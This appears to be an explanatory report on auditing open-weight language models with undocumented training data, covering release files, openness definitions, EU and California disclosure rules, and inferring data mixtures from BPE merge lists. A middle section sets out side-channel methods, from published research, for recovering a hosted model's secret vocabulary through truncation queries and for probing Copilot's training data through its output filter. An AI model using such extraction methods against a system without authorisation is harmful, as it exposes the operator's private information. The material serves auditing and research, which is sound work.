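# Auditing open-weight models whose training data and procedures are undocumented

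## What an open-weight release contains and what it leaves out

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its developer also publishes the data and code that produced them. Most are language models, which take a stretch of text, compute how likely each possible next piece is, and write by adding one piece after another. Companies run these models on their own machines, adapt them and build products on them, often knowing little about how the developer made them. In a third-party audit, someone independent of the developer examines the model to answer a stated question, such as whether its training text included a certain book or whether it descends from a competitor's model. The auditor usually starts with only the files the developer chose to publish.

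### The parts of a language model

The weights are the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes. Training adjusts them little by little until the model predicts text well. Nobody sets a weight by hand, and a single weight means nothing to a human reader.

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens (such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and passes the model a number for each. In *Tokenization in Transformers v5*, an explainer from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing models, "Hello world" becomes 9906 and 1917, where 1917 stands for "world" and the space before it. The full numbered list of tokens is the vocabulary. In the vocabulary of SmolLM3, one of Hugging Face's small models, number 91078 is ".languages", which looks very much like a fragment of program code.

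Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary by running an algorithm, usually byte-pair encoding (BPE), over a body of text called the tokenizer corpus. BPE repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair of units, so the vocabulary ends up containing strings that were frequent in that corpus. The corpus can differ from the model's training text, because a finished tokenizer works with any language model. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that many models share a tokenizer from OpenAI.

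The weights contain a row of numbers for each token, called its embedding, which the rest of the model uses to represent that token.

Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the longer phase, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous amount of text. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a usable one, typically through fine-tuning on example conversations, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's attempts at problems and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The text a model is trained on is called its training corpus.

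### The files of one release

OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. That is a long time ago by the standards of the field, but the larger one is a fair example because so many people took it up. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely developers use open models, puts its adoption at roughly 17 to 20 times the target for models of its size. The page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* on Hugging Face listed these files about two months after the release:

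| File | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 15 numbered "safetensors" files | 4.06 to 4.63 GB each | The weights, including the embeddings |
| model.safetensors.index.json | 54.5 kB | A map of which file holds which block of weights |
| config.json | 2.09 kB | The architecture as a list of settings |
| generation_config.json | 177 bytes | Defaults for writing text, such as the tokens at which to stop |
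| tokenizer.json | 27.9 MB | The vocabulary and the merge list, which is the ordered record of the pairs that BPE joined |
| tokenizer_config.json and special_tokens_map.json | 4.2 kB and 98 bytes | Settings for the tokenizer and its special tokens |
| chat_template.jinja | 16.7 kB | A small program that lays out a conversation as one string of text in the form the model expects |
| README.md, LICENSE, USAGE_POLICY | 7.11 kB, 11.4 kB, 201 bytes | Instructions, the Apache 2.0 licence and the conditions of use |

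OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* repository takes up 196 GB, but about two thirds of that is duplicate weights. The fifteen main weight files total about 65 GB. One subfolder holds the weights again in OpenAI's original format, and another, named after Apple's graphics software Metal, holds a third copy. The rest is 28 MB of tokenizer and about 100 kB of other files. The repository contains neither the training text nor the code that ran the training.

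### What OpenAI documented

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture in detail. The larger model has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer contains 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router that picks four of them for each token. As a result, only 5.1 billion parameters are used for each token. The card also gives the width of the model's internal representation (2,880 numbers), the layout of the attention mechanism that lets the model use earlier tokens, the maximum input length (131,072 tokens), and the compressed number format of the experts (4.25 bits per parameter). With these details and the configuration file, a competent engineer could build the same model with untrained weights.

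The gpt-oss documentation includes a useful paragraph on the tokenizer, o200k_harmony, which uses BPE and has 201,088 tokens. OpenAI made it by adding tokens for a new chat format to o200k, the tokenizer of its earlier models GPT-4o and o4-mini. Nearly all of the vocabulary is therefore older than gpt-oss, and any traces of text in it come from a corpus that OpenAI gathered for other models.

The chat format, which OpenAI calls harmony, gets a longer description. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a label identifies its author. The model should follow system messages over developer messages, developer messages over user messages, and so on down to tool output. Another label, the channel, separates the model's private reasoning from its tool calls and from the answer meant for the user.

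OpenAI describes the pretraining data in three sentences. The dataset is text only and has "trillions of tokens", with a focus on science and technology, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI filtered it for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. The model's knowledge ends in June 2024. OpenAI doesn't say whether "trillions" means two or twenty, name any website, book collection or code archive in the dataset, or give the proportions of its contents. The model card also reports the larger model's scores on a knowledge test in fourteen languages, including 85.9% in Spanish and 62.4% in Yoruba at the highest reasoning setting, but it doesn't say how much Yoruba text the dataset contains, so readers can't check whether a shortage of it explains the gap.

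OpenAI describes post-training in only slightly more detail. It reports that it used reinforcement learning techniques similar to those behind its o3 model, trained the open-weight model to use a web browser and a Python environment, and drew the problems from "coding, math, science, and more".

### Inspecting, documenting and reproducing

Whether an outsider can inspect a file, whether the developer has documented a fact, and whether someone could reproduce a training run are separate questions, though people often conflate them. The answer can easily be yes for some and no for others.

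An auditor needs only the weight files to inspect a model, and can use them to check the developer's stated parameter counts. OpenAI's model card lists 116.8 billion parameters, and the weight files total 65 GB. These figures are consistent if the expert blocks, which contain nearly all the parameters, use 4.25 bits per parameter and the rest use 16. At 16 bits throughout, a common format, the files would total about 234 GB. The auditor can check the embedding count in a similar way. A vocabulary of 201,088 tokens with 2,880 numbers each gives 579 million parameters, and two tables of that size, one for reading tokens and another for producing them, give the 1.16 billion that OpenAI lists.

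The released files sometimes contradict the documentation. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a discussion thread on an OpenAI model's Hugging Face page, a user reported discrepancies between the released chat template and OpenAI's published description of the format. Another user, kdduha, asked on the page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* why the tokenizer's settings allowed an effectively infinite input when the documented limit was 131,072 tokens. These bugs are small, but the users found them without OpenAI's help and could not have found them in the model card.

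A documented fact is one that the developer has stated, and outsiders may be unable to check it. For example, OpenAI says it filtered biosecurity text, but the release contains neither the filter nor the text that passed through it. An auditor can question the model about pathogens, but uninformed answers could result from a good filter, a corpus that never had much biology in it, or post-training that taught the model to hold back.

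Reproduction has the most requirements: the training text or something very close to it, the code, the settings, the order of the stages, and the hardware. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100s. Few outsiders could pay for that even if they had every file, so an auditor of a large model mostly works by inspection and treats the documentation as claims to test.

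### Open weights and open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a separate definition for AI in 2024. Under this definition, a system is open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share it. OSI holds that people can exercise those freedoms only if the developer releases the parameters, the complete source code for training and running the system (including the code that filtered the data), and what OSI calls data information. The data information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must cover where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and must list where to obtain every part that is public or for sale.

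gpt-oss includes the parameters this standard requires but none of the other components. Its Apache licence is approved for software by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), but a licence governs what people may do with the files they receive and does not determine which files are released. OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* similarly notes that half of ten heavily used models carry an approved licence, but that this does not mean they meet the AI definition.

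The Open Source Initiative (OSI) does not require developers to release the training text itself. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, it argues that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems trainable on open data alone, and that the definition is meant to enable full reproduction without requiring it. Antipov (2026), in *Слово «open» стало любимым маркетингом ИИ*, an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab, reports that some critics find the definition too soft and think "open source" loses its usual meaning when the original training material is missing. The dispute matters to auditors because a careful description of a corpus would answer many questions about a model outright, but it is a poor substitute for the text when measuring how often a test gives the wrong answer.

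Hardly any well-known release comes with even a description of its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a recurring survey by the maker of the Firefox browser, covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none ships the data recipe that OSI asks for. It is not clear what test each release failed, because the ten criteria printed beneath the count, such as free redistribution and technology-neutral licensing, come from OSI's older definition for software, which does not cover training data. Mozilla also chose the sixteen releases itself. In the report's introduction, its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, praises a Swiss consortium for releasing weights, data and training code together. The finding therefore applies to prominent releases, not to every model that one can download, and it is broadly consistent with the gpt-oss card.

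Because "open" can describe many different combinations of released and withheld parts, several bodies now prefer to grade a release part by part. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* treats openness as a gradient, on which a model can have open weights and closed data. The European Open Source AI Index, a public comparison of models, scores them on fourteen dimensions. On source code, it contrasts BloomZ, whose developers published the code they used to train, fine-tune and run it, with Meta's Llama, which comes only with scripts for running it. According to Antipov, the digital ministers of the G7 countries also advised in May 2026 against calling a model simply "open" where a more exact label fits.

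### Models with public training data

A few developers publish their data. The best known of these fully open models are SmolLM from Hugging Face, OLMo from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative. Apertus, built by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its makers state that they have documented its data, code, weights and methods and made them all reproducible. More recently, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) came with data mixtures, training code and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every major stage of training.

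Even a fully open release can have gaps. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the training settings for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and links them to OLMo-core, the public code that trained the base models. At the time, that code handled everything up to fine-tuning on examples, but its support for reinforcement learning was unfinished, so repeating the later stages required other code.

Models with published training data, such as OLMo, matter to auditors mainly because they provide ground truth. If an investigator estimates how much of a model's training text was computer code, nobody outside OpenAI can check the estimate for gpt-oss, but the investigator can check the estimate for OLMo against the published corpus. Membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text or dataset was used in training, depends even more on such models. Measuring its false-positive rate, the share of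 absent texts that it wrongly flags, requires texts that were certainly absent from training. Public checkpoints also let researchers study how a model changes during training. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James describes a study in which researchers inserted new information into OLMo's training data and watched the model memorise and then forget it, which they could do only because the data and checkpoints were public.

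It is less certain how far results from these models carry over to commercial ones. Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reports that Apertus has had more than four million downloads but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. A method that rarely errs on Apertus or OLMo might err more often on a model with a different mix of text and much heavier post-training, so error rates from fully open models are probably best read as a rough guide. A developer can also publish the entire training corpus but use a tokenizer vocabulary that someone else built on undisclosed text. In that case, auditors have no known answer against which to check inferences from the model's vocabulary.

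### What an outsider may ask

The documentation for gpt-oss describes the training text in three sentences, but the model's vocabulary and weights were both derived from text. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) reports evidence that a vocabulary can retain traces of its corpus, and that an investigator can read these traces without examining the weights.

Developers often start from weights that someone else has trained, and they do not always disclose this. Even a candid statement about earlier models may leave a model's origin unclear. For example, OpenAI writes that gpt-oss builds on the architectures of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but this describes only its design and leaves open whether any existing model's weights or outputs were used to make it.

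The small files in a release give an outsider a little information about how the developer trained the model. For example, the special tokens and chat template of gpt-oss preserve the conventions of its post-training, including the separate channel for calling tools. No file records the problems OpenAI set, how it scored the answers or how many rounds it ran. An outsider can infer these only from their effects on the weights and on what the model writes.

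## Why tokenizers are published and training data is not

Most open-weight releases, like that of gpt-oss, include the tokenizer and leave out the training text. The obvious explanation is that developers publish what people need in order to use the model. It rests on three premises:

1. Nobody can use a model's weights without its exact vocabulary.
2. Customers who pay by the token need the tokenizer to check their bills.
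3. Nobody needs the training text to run the model.

A developer who wants people to use a model therefore has to release its vocabulary but can withhold its training data. This argument holds up well for open-weight models. Billing adds little reason to publish their tokenizers, and matters mainly for models that stay on the developer's own servers.

### What running a model requires

A model uses each token number to pick a row of its embedding table. In the Hugging Face example, 1917 stands for "world", so row 1917 is the model's representation of that word. If someone pairs the same weights with a vocabulary in which 1917 stands for a comma, the model will process "world" wherever the user typed a comma. The wrong vocabulary also turns a sensible answer into gibberish, because the model gives every token number a score and a program looks up the chosen number in the vocabulary to get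 text.

Shipping the tokenizer as a sealed program wouldn't hide its vocabulary, because the program has to convert any number the model might produce back into text. A user of gpt-oss could feed it every number from 0 to 201,087 and record the output. The numbering often reveals the merge list as well. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) points out that each token's number corresponds to the step at which BPE created it.

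For a hosted model, the main reason to publish the tokenizer is billing, since the developer's servers process customers' text and nobody outside needs the vocabulary. Tong and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek released their tokenizers so that customers could check token counts. They list five model families with downloadable tokenizers (LLaMA, Gemini, GPT-3, Nemotron and DeepSeek), and in each case the developer built the tokenizer on the model's own pretraining data or, for GPT-3, on one part of it. But a developer can charge by the token without publishing its tokenizer. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) noted that the Claude chatbot's tokenizer was secret at the time, although Anthropic had paying customers.

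Running a model takes no training text, which is easy to confirm with gpt-oss because it still works from its downloaded files on a computer disconnected from the internet. Among hosted systems, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot is an exception. It has an optional filter that blocks output matching its training code, so it has to check a record of that code whenever it writes with the filter on. Users can then infer what the training data contains, because a passage that Copilot can write with the filter on probably wasn't in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with code added to a popular project at different dates. They found that Copilot could write everything added after October 2021, which was probably when GitHub last collected data. A developer who shipped such a filter with open weights would give every user a way to check what is in the training data.

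### Recovering a secret vocabulary

Keeping a tokenizer on the server doesn't fully protect it. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an outsider can work out its vocabulary by asking the model about a colour.

A model can take in only a fixed number of tokens, N, and the method depends on the way some systems truncate longer inputs, by dropping the oldest text. The investigator writes "My favorite color is red", then a long stretch of padding, then "My favorite color is". Nearly any model continues with "red" as long as the opening sentence still fits, but once the padding has pushed that sentence out, the remaining input doesn't indicate the color. The investigator can therefore tell from the reply whether the padding fit.

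Suppose the investigator wants to know whether "th" is a single token. The padding is "th" repeated 3N/4 times, which is 750 times if the limit N is 1,000 tokens. If "th" is one token, the padding takes up 750 tokens and the model answers "red". If the tokenizer splits it into "t" and "h", the padding takes up 1,500 tokens and the opening sentence no longer fits within the limit.

BPE builds every token by joining two shorter ones, starting from the 256 possible bytes. An investigator can therefore find the whole vocabulary by starting with a list of the bytes, testing every pair, adding the pairs that turn out to be tokens, and repeating with the longer list.

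Debenedetti and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-2, whose public vocabulary let them check the result. They recovered the entire vocabulary, including the Reddit usernames "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan", in 819,869,857 queries. At 100 queries a second, that would take about 95 days. Even with GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, the padding would total roughly a trillion tokens. The limit for gpt-oss is 128 times higher, so each query would need about 128 times as much padding.

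Finding out how a model splits a particular text takes much less work. The same researchers needed about 30,000 queries per megabyte of Wikipedia, and fewer per megabyte as the text got longer. Knowing these splits is enough to check whether one company's model uses another's tokenizer.

A service that reports token counts makes all this easier, because the investigator can send "th" and see whether the count goes up by one or two. So a developer who charges by the token can't keep the vocabulary secret without withholding the exact counts that customers need to check their bills.

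### Reasons for withholding the data

Developers can leave out the training text because a model runs without it, but that doesn't explain why most of them refuse to publish it. Apertus's developers publish theirs, and this doesn't make the model run any worse.

Some of the most direct evidence on why developers withhold training data points to fear of copyright suits. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told California lawmakers not to make developers disclose to copyright holders whether their works are in a training set. A published list of sources would help identify possible claimants. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had trained models on Reddit users' data without permission. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that such litigation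 has given developers an incentive to be opaque. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that none of the summaries developers had published under EU law by August 2026 mentioned any data source then at issue in a lawsuit over AI training. This is consistent with fear of litigation, though a developer that denies using a source would also leave it out.

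Developers also describe their data as a trade secret, a claim that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, has made in court. The think tank Open Future doubts there is much of a secret to protect. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, it suggests that developers may be reluctant to admit that they all pretrain on essentially the same public text. Open Future may be right about the sources, but how a developer filters the text and how much of each kind it includes could still be secrets worth protecting, because two companies can start from the same web crawl and end up with quite different corpora.

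Competition and legal risk are hard to separate as reasons for withholding training data. OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but nothing comparable for GPT-4, according to Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act*. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) blame the "AI race" for the industry's wider move away from disclosure, and say that developers wanted both a competitive edge and less liability. The timing of OpenAI's change fits either motive, because ChatGPT came out between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and its success gave OpenAI more to lose to rivals and made it a more attractive target for lawsuits.

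Licensed and personal data give developers a better excuse for withholding a corpus. A contract that lets a developer train on a newspaper's archive doesn't normally let the developer republish it, and publishing a corpus that contains personal details would spread them further. The developers of Apertus avoided the problem through their choice of data. The Swiss National AI Institute reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) that version 1.5 used no commercially licensed datasets, no private datasets from third parties and no user data. Contracts and privacy are reasons to withhold the text itself, but they hardly justify withholding the names of public datasets or a list of the main websites. Developers more likely withhold those because of concerns about lawsuits and competition.

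### Whether developers will start hiding tokenizers

As outsiders get better at drawing conclusions from vocabularies, developers have more reason to hide or clean them. An open-weight developer can't hide the vocabulary but can clean it, for example by removing rare strings. Tong and colleagues found that removing infrequent tokens gives only partial protection and makes a tokenizer compress text less well, so the same document takes more tokens and more computation to process.

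Adopting an existing tokenizer takes less work than training a new one, and developers already do it for ordinary engineering reasons. This weakens the link between a model's vocabulary and its training text, even if the developer conceals nothing. OpenAI extended an older tokenizer for gpt-oss. The Swiss National AI Institute built the Apertus tokenizer on one from the French developer Mistral AI, so the model's vocabulary is mostly evidence about text that Mistral chose, even though the Apertus training data is public.

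Developers seem most likely to clean a tokenizer deliberately when its corpus is private. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a tokenizer built on medical records. Unusual terms from those records could end up in the vocabulary, where anyone could read them. For general-purpose models, auditors will probably lose more evidence to tokenizer reuse than to secrecy. Developers can't withdraw the vocabularies they have already released because copies are on too many computers.

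### The duty to publish a summary in the EU

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has applied to new models on the EU market since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

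The Act has to reconcile two aims. The summary should help copyright holders and others to enforce their rights, but it should also respect trade secrets, so the Act's preamble asks for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) turns this into a form. A developer must give:

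- the amount of each kind of data, as one of three ranges (for text, under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion)
- the name of every large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, with a link where there is one
- whether it licensed data from copyright holders, and whether that data was text, images, audio or video
- the names of other private datasets, but only if they are already public knowledge
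- the names of its web crawlers (programs that collect web pages), the dates of collection, and the domain names in the top 10% by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies
- whether it used data from its own users, and from which services
- the names of any models on the market that generated training text for it.

The European Commission lets developers report the amount of training text as a range, and the middle range spans a factor of 10,000. It does not ask for the proportions of the data mixture, which it considers commercially sensitive, and it mentions tokenization only as something developers may explain in an optional comments box. Even with a perfect summary, an auditor might therefore not know which text the developer used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary.

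One disclosure field requires a developer that modified someone else's general-purpose model to name that model, and another requires a developer that trained on such a model's output to name the model that produced it. An auditor who suspects that a model derives from an undisclosed one can at least check the suspicion against the developer's formal statement.

The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some duties, provided that the models don't pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These developers don't have to prepare the technical documentation that regulators can request, or the information package for companies that build on the model. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law, and the European Commission states explicitly that they must publish the summary of their training data.

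The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it examines a summary, it checks whether the developer has filled in the form properly, not whether a particular work was in the data.

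The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered copyright, safety and cybersecurity, the news site Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, did not say which companies had received them.

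### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Its disclosure duty, now in Civil Code section 3111, covers any system available to Californians, whether or not they pay, so it includes free downloads. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, lists twelve required categories of information, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them, and whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning text or images generated by an AI model.

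xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to Goodwin (2026), it wants the court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently bar the state's attorney general from enforcing it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, sets out the two grounds. xAI argues that the law makes it give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment's protection of property, and that it compels speech in violation of the First.

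In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The constitutional questions remain open. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where California argued that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as reported in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The court heard the appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

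xAI has published EU summaries for at least two Grok models. This weakens its case a little, because it shows that a company can describe its data publicly without revealing what it considers secret. But the Commission designed its form to leave out trade secrets, and xAI can reply that California's categories require more disclosure. How much more they require in practice depends on the least detail a developer can give and still comply.

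### Two disclosures compared

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 270 words long and covers all of the company's generative AI systems. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is a completed EU form for one open-weight model, Ministral 3 8B, and is five pages long.

| Subject | OpenAI, California | Mistral AI, EU |
|---|---|---|
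| Models covered | All systems offered in California | Three versions of Ministral 3 8B |
| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual content | More than 10 trillion tokens of text; 1 million to 1 billion images |
| Named datasets | None | Common Crawl, without a version |
| Data from third parties | Yes, from partners it does not name | Yes, under agreements with parties it does not name |
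| Web crawling | Not mentioned | Yes; "NA" for the crawlers' names, and types of website in place of a list of domains |
| User data | Yes, with an opt-out | Yes, with an opt-out |
| Synthetic data | Yes, no details | Yes, from Mistral Small 3.1, Mistral Medium 3, other internal models and third parties |
| Copyright | Some data "may be protected by copyright" | Crawlers obey websites' instructions to keep out; suppliers respect opt-outs |
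| Personal information | Some data may include it | "Strict privacy safeguards" for user data |
| Cleaning | "A variety of techniques" | Filters, removal of duplicates, safety classifiers |
| Dates | Collection from about 2018 to the present; first use in 2021 | Collection up to July 2025 |
| Earlier model | Not mentioned | Mistral Small 3.1 |

OpenAI addresses most of the subjects in the Californian law but gives almost no information that would distinguish its data from anyone else's. For example, it says that the data "may be protected by copyright", but a novelist can't tell from this whether a particular novel was used. One of the few specific facts it gives is that it first used its datasets in 2021, which is puzzling because it released GPT-3 in 2020. Perhaps the date refers only to the systems that the law covers.

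Mistral reveals more, mostly because the Commission asks for more in its form. The most useful entry for an auditor is probably the last row of the table, where Mistral says it developed this model from Mistral Small 3.1. The section on web crawling is much less useful. The Commission asks for a list of domain names, but Mistral writes that they included "general-knowledge websites" and specialised resources such as academic repositories. It names only Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages with a new version every few weeks or months, so nobody can tell from the form which pages Mistral might have used.

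Some of Mistral's answers are also hard to reconcile. It ticks "no" for data from users' interactions with the model and "yes" for data from its other services, then explains that it trained the model on "user interaction data". It dates the document 31 July 2025 but gives the model's release date as 2 December 2025.

The form allows a much better answer. In its summary for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute reports 17 trillion tokens of text, names and links its large text datasets, explains how it filtered them, and points to an exhaustive list and to the code that prepared the data. Even this summary is incomplete, because the institute ticks "yes" for web crawlers and synthetic data but leaves out the details that should follow.

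### First results

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index compares how much developers disclose, and its December 2025 edition provides a baseline from just before the Californian law took effect. Orr reports that the composition of training data was still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems in that edition, particularly how developers acquired the data and its characteristics.

The first disclosures under the Californian law changed little. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes those from OpenAI and Anthropic as general, without the dataset details that companies consider competitively sensitive. Orr calls the result "transparency theater", a phrase borrowed from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, and argues that even a fuller list would not explain why developers chose the data they did.

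The EU duty had little effect on the largest companies until enforcement approached. In March 2026, seven months after the duty took effect, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Of the five summaries they reviewed from other developers, only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office could start issuing fines, which suggests that the threat of penalties does lead companies to publish.

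It has been less successful at producing detail. By 7 August the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries. The average grade was about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, and no developer had listed the websites it crawled. The lab has since found 80, and publishes its grades in *GPAI Training Transparency*, using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. These are the grades for some of the open-weight models:

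| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| Ministral 3 8B | Mistral | C | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades reflect how well each developer answered the questions, and the lab can't confirm that the answers are true. Anyone can download all of these models, but their developers have documented the training data anywhere from very well to hardly at all. The best grades went mostly to small organisations that train on public data. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, close to the middle of the open-weight models.

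Some important open-weight models have no summary among the 80 that the AI Accountability Lab collected. None of the 80 comes from Moonshot or Alibaba, the Chinese companies behind the Kimi and Qwen models. The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. One of them is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the month the duty to publish summaries began. For that model's pretraining data, an auditor has three sentences in the model card and a 270-word statement OpenAI wrote for California, which doesn't name gpt-oss.

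## Estimating the make-up of the training text from a vocabulary

OpenAI did not disclose the proportions of the different kinds of text used to train gpt-oss, but it published the tokenizer's merge list. BPE orders merges by how often each pair of units occurred in the tokenizer corpus, and those frequencies depend on the mix of text. Someone with samples of English, German, code and so on can therefore estimate the mix from the merge order. This estimate is for the tokenizer corpus, which may differ from the training corpus.

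### How BPE builds a vocabulary

A developer first splits the tokenizer corpus into words, so in most tokenizers no token spans two words. BPE then breaks each word into its smallest units, usually bytes. An unaccented letter is one byte, so the units in this example are letters.

An example corpus has thirteen words: "the" six times, "that" twice, and the German words "der" three times and "den" twice. At each step, BPE counts how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs, joins the most frequent pair wherever it appears, and adds the result to the vocabulary.

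| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 8 | th | th·e, th·a·t, d·e·r, d·e·n |
| 2 | th + e | 6 | the | the, th·a·t, d·e·r, d·e·n |
| 3 | d + e | 5 | de | the, th·a·t, de·r, de·n |
| 4 | de + r | 3 | der | the, th·a·t, der, de·n |

At the first step, the pair "t" + "h" occurs eight times, "h" + "e" six times, and "d" + "e" five times, so BPE creates "th". Every "h" in the corpus follows a "t", so this merge leaves no separate "h", and the pair "h" + "e" disappears. BPE therefore has to recount the pairs after each merge.

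The vocabulary now has eleven tokens: seven letters and four joined units. Real BPE runs often take more than 100,000 steps. To split new text, the tokenizer replays the merges in order, so "then" becomes "th", "e" and "n" after the first merge, and "the" and "n" after the second.

Halving the English and doubling the German gives three occurrences of "the", one of "that", six of "der" and four of "den". The pair "d" + "e" now occurs ten times and "t" + "h" only four, so BPE creates "de" first, even though only the shares of the two languages have changed.

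Some of this can be seen just by reading real merge lists. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) prints the first fifty merges of several well-known tokenizers. GPT-2's list begins by joining a space to "t", as at the start of "the", while GPT-3.5's begins by joining spaces to one another, as one would expect if the corpus contained a lot of indented code. The tokenizer of Anthropic's early Claude models has "self", a word common in Python programs, among its first fifty merges.

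### Turning merges into inequalities

Hayase and colleagues turned this kind of reading into a calculation they call data mixture inference. It relies on the fact that the pair BPE joins at each step is at least as frequent as every other pair at that step.

Suppose an investigator knows that a tokenizer corpus contained only English and German, and wants to find the English share, *a*. The investigator counts pairs in a sample of each language. These invented figures are per 1,000 pairs:

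| Pair | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 2 |
| de | 5 | 25 |
| he, recounted after the merge of "th" | 20 | 4 |

If the merge list begins with "th", then "th" was at least as common in the mixture as "de":

$$30a + 2(1-a) \ge 5a + 25(1-a)$$

This simplifies to 48*a* ≥ 23, so English made up at least 23/48 of the corpus, or 48%. The investigator then applies the merge to both samples and recounts. Joining "t" and "h" uses up the "he" inside "the", which leaves 20 in English and 4 in German, while the counts for "de" stay as they were. If "de" comes second in the merge list, it beat "he":

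$$5a + 25(1-a) \ge 20a + 4(1-a)$$

This simplifies to 36*a* ≤ 21, so English made up at most 21/36, or 58%, of the text. Comparing two merges with one rival each has narrowed the English share to a range ten percentage points wide.

The general form handles any number of categories. Write $\alpha_i$ for the unknown share of category *i*, and $c_{i,p}$ for the number of times a pair *p* occurs in the sample of that category at a given step. If BPE joined the pair *m* at that step, then for every rival pair *p*

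$$\sum_i \alpha_i \, c_{i,m} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i \, c_{i,p}$$

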